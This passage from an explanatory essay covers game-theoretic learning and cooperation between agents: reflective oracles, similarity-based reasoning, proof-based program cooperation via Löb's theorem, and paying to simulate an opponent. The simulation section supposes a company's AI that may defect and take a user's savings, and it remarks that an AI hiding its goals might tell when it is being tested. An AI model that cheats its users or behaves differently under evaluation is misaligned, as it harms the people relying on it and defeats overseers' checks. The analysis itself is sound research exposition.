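The two theorems are consistent because the players in Foster and Young's games almost never both have a grain of truth. John Nachbar, another economist, argued that this condition is hard to meet in games of this kind. Suppose each player in matching pennies believes the other chooses heads with some fixed but unknown probability. A rational player with this belief chooses heads for certain on some days and tails for certain on others, which is a strategy the opponent didn't think possible.

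Adding the missing strategy to the opponent's prior doesn't solve the problem, because it changes the opponent's predictions and therefore the opponent's best strategy, which may now be missing from the first player's prior. Adding that strategy changes the first player's best strategy again. The players need a set of strategies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about which strategy in the set the other player will use.

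A shared goal doesn't guarantee success either. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) describes a game in which Alice gets 2 points a round if she and Bob both go left or both go right, nothing if they go different ways, and 1 point if Bob takes a safe option. Bob might go left, but switch permanently to the safe option if Alice ever goes right. Or he might go right, and switch if she ever goes left. Alice has to guess on her first move, so she can't expect more than 1.5 points a round, although she could have got 2 if she had known which strategy Bob was using.

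This Bob is unusually unforgiving, but Loftin and Oliehoek also prove that no learning algorithm always does as well as the best fixed choice, even against partners who would eventually respond to any fixed choice in the same way, whatever happened earlier. Such a partner can keep increasing how long Alice must stick with one choice before his behaviour settles, so she never learns enough from her experiments.

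### Escaping the circle with randomness

Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein published a solution to the grain-of-truth problem in 2016 that uses a reflective oracle. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can always answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a given program's probability of outputting 1 is greater than a given number q. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above q and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly q.

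The oracle can handle a program that contradicts its answers because it is sometimes allowed to answer at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite yes or a definite no would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 0.5, the one case where the oracle may answer at random. If the query used 0.7 instead, the oracle would need to answer yes 30% of the time.

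Two agents can use the oracle to compare their options. When an agent finds its options exactly equal, the oracle answers at random, with probabilities that make the agent choose each option as often as the other agent predicts. In matching pennies, each player would choose heads half the time.

In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) constructs a large set of possible environments, including some with agents that reason about the same set. He proves that agents can learn to play close to an equilibrium in any unknown computable environment they share. The agents repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and act as if it were true.

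This is consistent with Foster and Young's theorem because payoffs in their games come from a continuous range, so a player can't give every possible value a positive probability. The hypotheses in Leike's set can be numbered one by one, which allows each to have a positive prior probability. The solution is far from practical. A program can approximate a suitable oracle by revising its answers until they stop changing, but it may never be possible to tell that they have stopped.

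Meulemans and colleagues extend this work to agents that treat themselves as part of the world. Most models separate an agent from its environment, so the agent predicts everything except its own actions. Their agents instead consider whole "universes" that include the agent itself, and predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent's actions are then evidence about what similar agents will do.

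For example, consider a prisoner's dilemma in which two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that expects a similar agent to make the same choice as itself with probability s expects 3s points from cooperating and

1 × s + 5 × (1 − s) = 5 − 4s

from defecting. Cooperating is better if s is above 5/7, or about 71%. An agent that treats the two choices as independent will always defect. Whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence in this way is the same dispute that Hofstadter's game with 20 players raised.

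If the agents give simpler universes a higher prior, they will favour universes with similar agents, because describing two copies of a program takes hardly more space than describing one. They therefore don't need a special rule to notice similarity. Meulemans and colleagues prove that universal priors exist that contain a grain of truth for such agents. The agents' predictions then become accurate, and each ends up acting nearly optimally according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. Those beliefs can still be wrong about choices the agent never makes. For example, an agent that always defects may never find out what a similar agent would have done if the first had cooperated.

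### Programs that read each other's code

Two programs could predict each other by reading each other's code instead of learning from past behaviour. Suppose both play the prisoner's dilemma by the rule "run the other program against me, and copy its choice". A runs B to find out what B will choose, but B starts by running A, which starts by running B, and so on, so neither program ever reaches a choice.

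Neither program can finish. If A finished, its run would contain a complete but shorter run of B, which would contain a complete but even shorter run of A. A's run would then be shorter than itself, which is impossible.

Randomness can stop this regress too. Oesterheld suggested in 2019 that each program should cooperate with a small probability, such as 5%, and otherwise simulate the other program and copy its move. Eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates without checking, and the others copy it in turn. With a 5% probability, this takes a chain of 20 programs on average. A program that always defects can exploit this rule only 5% of the time.

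*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a way for two programs to predict each other without running each other. Each program looks for a mathematical proof, based on both programs' code, that the other will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is such a proof and defects if there isn't.

Two such programs seem likely to wait for each other for ever, but in fact they cooperate. The explanation uses Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to standard systems of mathematical proof. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate:

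1. Suppose there is a proof of P. It shows that B cooperates, so A cooperates. It also shows that A cooperates, so B cooperates. P is therefore true.
2. Step 1 relies only on the programs' code and basic facts about proofs, so the system can prove it. In other words, it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
4. Both programs find that a proof exists, so both cooperate.

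Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. The proof uses a statement L that means "if L is provable, then P is true". Suppose L is provable. The system can then prove that L is provable, by checking the proof. Combining this with L gives a proof of P, so by the theorem's assumption, P is true. This shows that if L is provable, then P is true, which is what L means. The system has therefore proved L, and P follows.

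A program of this kind never cooperates with one that defects against it, as long as the proof system proves only true statements. It can also cooperate with programs that aren't exact copies of it, because the proof is about what the other program does, not how its code is written.

A small change to the rule can reverse the result. If each program instead cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect, both defect, even though this rule sounds more generous. If there were a proof that both defect, each program would find it and defect. By Löb's theorem, this implies that such a proof exists.

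Proof-based cooperation has practical limits too. A program searching for a proof that doesn't exist would search for ever, so a real program has to stop at some point and defect. Andrew Critch later extended Löb's theorem to searches of limited length and showed that cooperation is still possible if the limit is long enough. Each side also needs the other's actual code, which must be simple enough to reason about. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, so there may be no manageable proof that it will cooperate, even if it would. The proof-seeking program would then defect against it.

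### Paying to simulate the other player

Simulation is simpler when only one side can do it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to find out exactly what the other will do. In its main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting a company's AI manage them. If the AI cooperates, Alice and the company make $25,000 each. If it defects, it takes her savings and the profit.

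The company decides in advance what the AI will do. Alice can trust it, walk away, or pay $7,000 to run its code first and trust it only if it cooperates. The table shows the results in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice runs the code first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

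If Alice can't simulate the AI, she walks away, because the company would gain by cheating her. If she can, there is an equilibrium in which the AI cheats 7% of the time, and Alice runs its code five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking. In that equilibrium she makes $16,250 on average and the company makes $25,000. Some cheating remains because Alice wouldn't pay to check an AI that never cheated. Simulation doesn't guarantee cooperation, because there is still an equilibrium in which she walks away.

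Alice wouldn't run the simulation more often if it were cheaper. If running the code cost $1,000, she would still do so five times in six, because that is how often she must check to leave the company with no reason to cheat more or less. The AI would defect less often, only 1% of the time. If running the code cost more than $20,000, Alice would never do it.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap enough simulation makes an outcome possible that is better for both players whenever lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation. In other games it can do harm:

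- If one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. Someone who has to hide a number from a guesser is worse off if the guesser can run a copy of them.
- Simulation can hurt the simulator. Suppose a car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, and the seller would accept $8,000. If the buyer can run the seller's program, the seller can use a program that refuses anything below $9,500. The buyer sees this and has to pay $9,500 or lose the car. A buyer who couldn't see the program might have got a lower price.
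- Both players can lose. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, two people could start a profitable business if one of them protected the profits with a password. If the other could simulate the choice of password and steal the money, the first would refuse to start the business.

These results assume that simulation is perfectly reliable and reveals even the outcome of a coin toss. They also assume that the company doesn't give Alice false code or change it afterwards, and that the AI can't tell whether Alice is testing it. An AI that conceals its goals might well be able to tell.

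### When one side is much more capable

Most of these results concern players of similar ability, such as two copies of the same language model. A large gap in ability removes some of the difficulties. A person who tries to escape a very capable AI's prediction by copying its calculation will run out of time, so by Lewis and Richardson's argument the AI can succeed. But the person can still choose at random, for example by tossing a coin. Unless the AI can predict the randomising device, it will then be right half the time with two equally likely options and 1% of the time with 100, however capable it is.

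The circle of beliefs also becomes easier to break, because the people may have only a simple idea of the AI, such as "it starts low and then raises its offer". The AI's prior needs to include the ways people actually learn and respond, but adding this idea doesn't set off an endless series of revisions if the people don't change it. The AI can then learn to predict them even if they never learn to predict it. This is consistent with Foster and Young's theorem, which implies only that at least one player fails to learn to predict the other.

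Even a very capable AI would still need information about the agents it is predicting. In Loftin and Oliehoek's example, Alice couldn't know which of the possible Bobs she faced before her first move, however intelligent she was. GPT-5.4 predicted its hide-and-seek opponents accurately only when it had the rules they followed.

A gap in ability can make trust harder for the weaker side. A person can't check a proof about a program too complicated to analyse, and a weaker AI that simulates a stronger one is more likely to give away that it is running a test. The stronger side may have a reason to solve this problem, because in Alice's game the company earns nothing if she walks away. The company could leave the decision to a short program that she can check, provided she can also confirm that this program is the one that will run.

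The gap in predictive ability also affects who gains from prediction. If the buyer's AI can predict a human seller but the seller can't predict the AI, the two may reach a deal that mistrust would otherwise have prevented. But if the AI works out that the seller would accept $8,000, it has no reason to offer $9,000 unless the seller can convincingly commit to refusing less.
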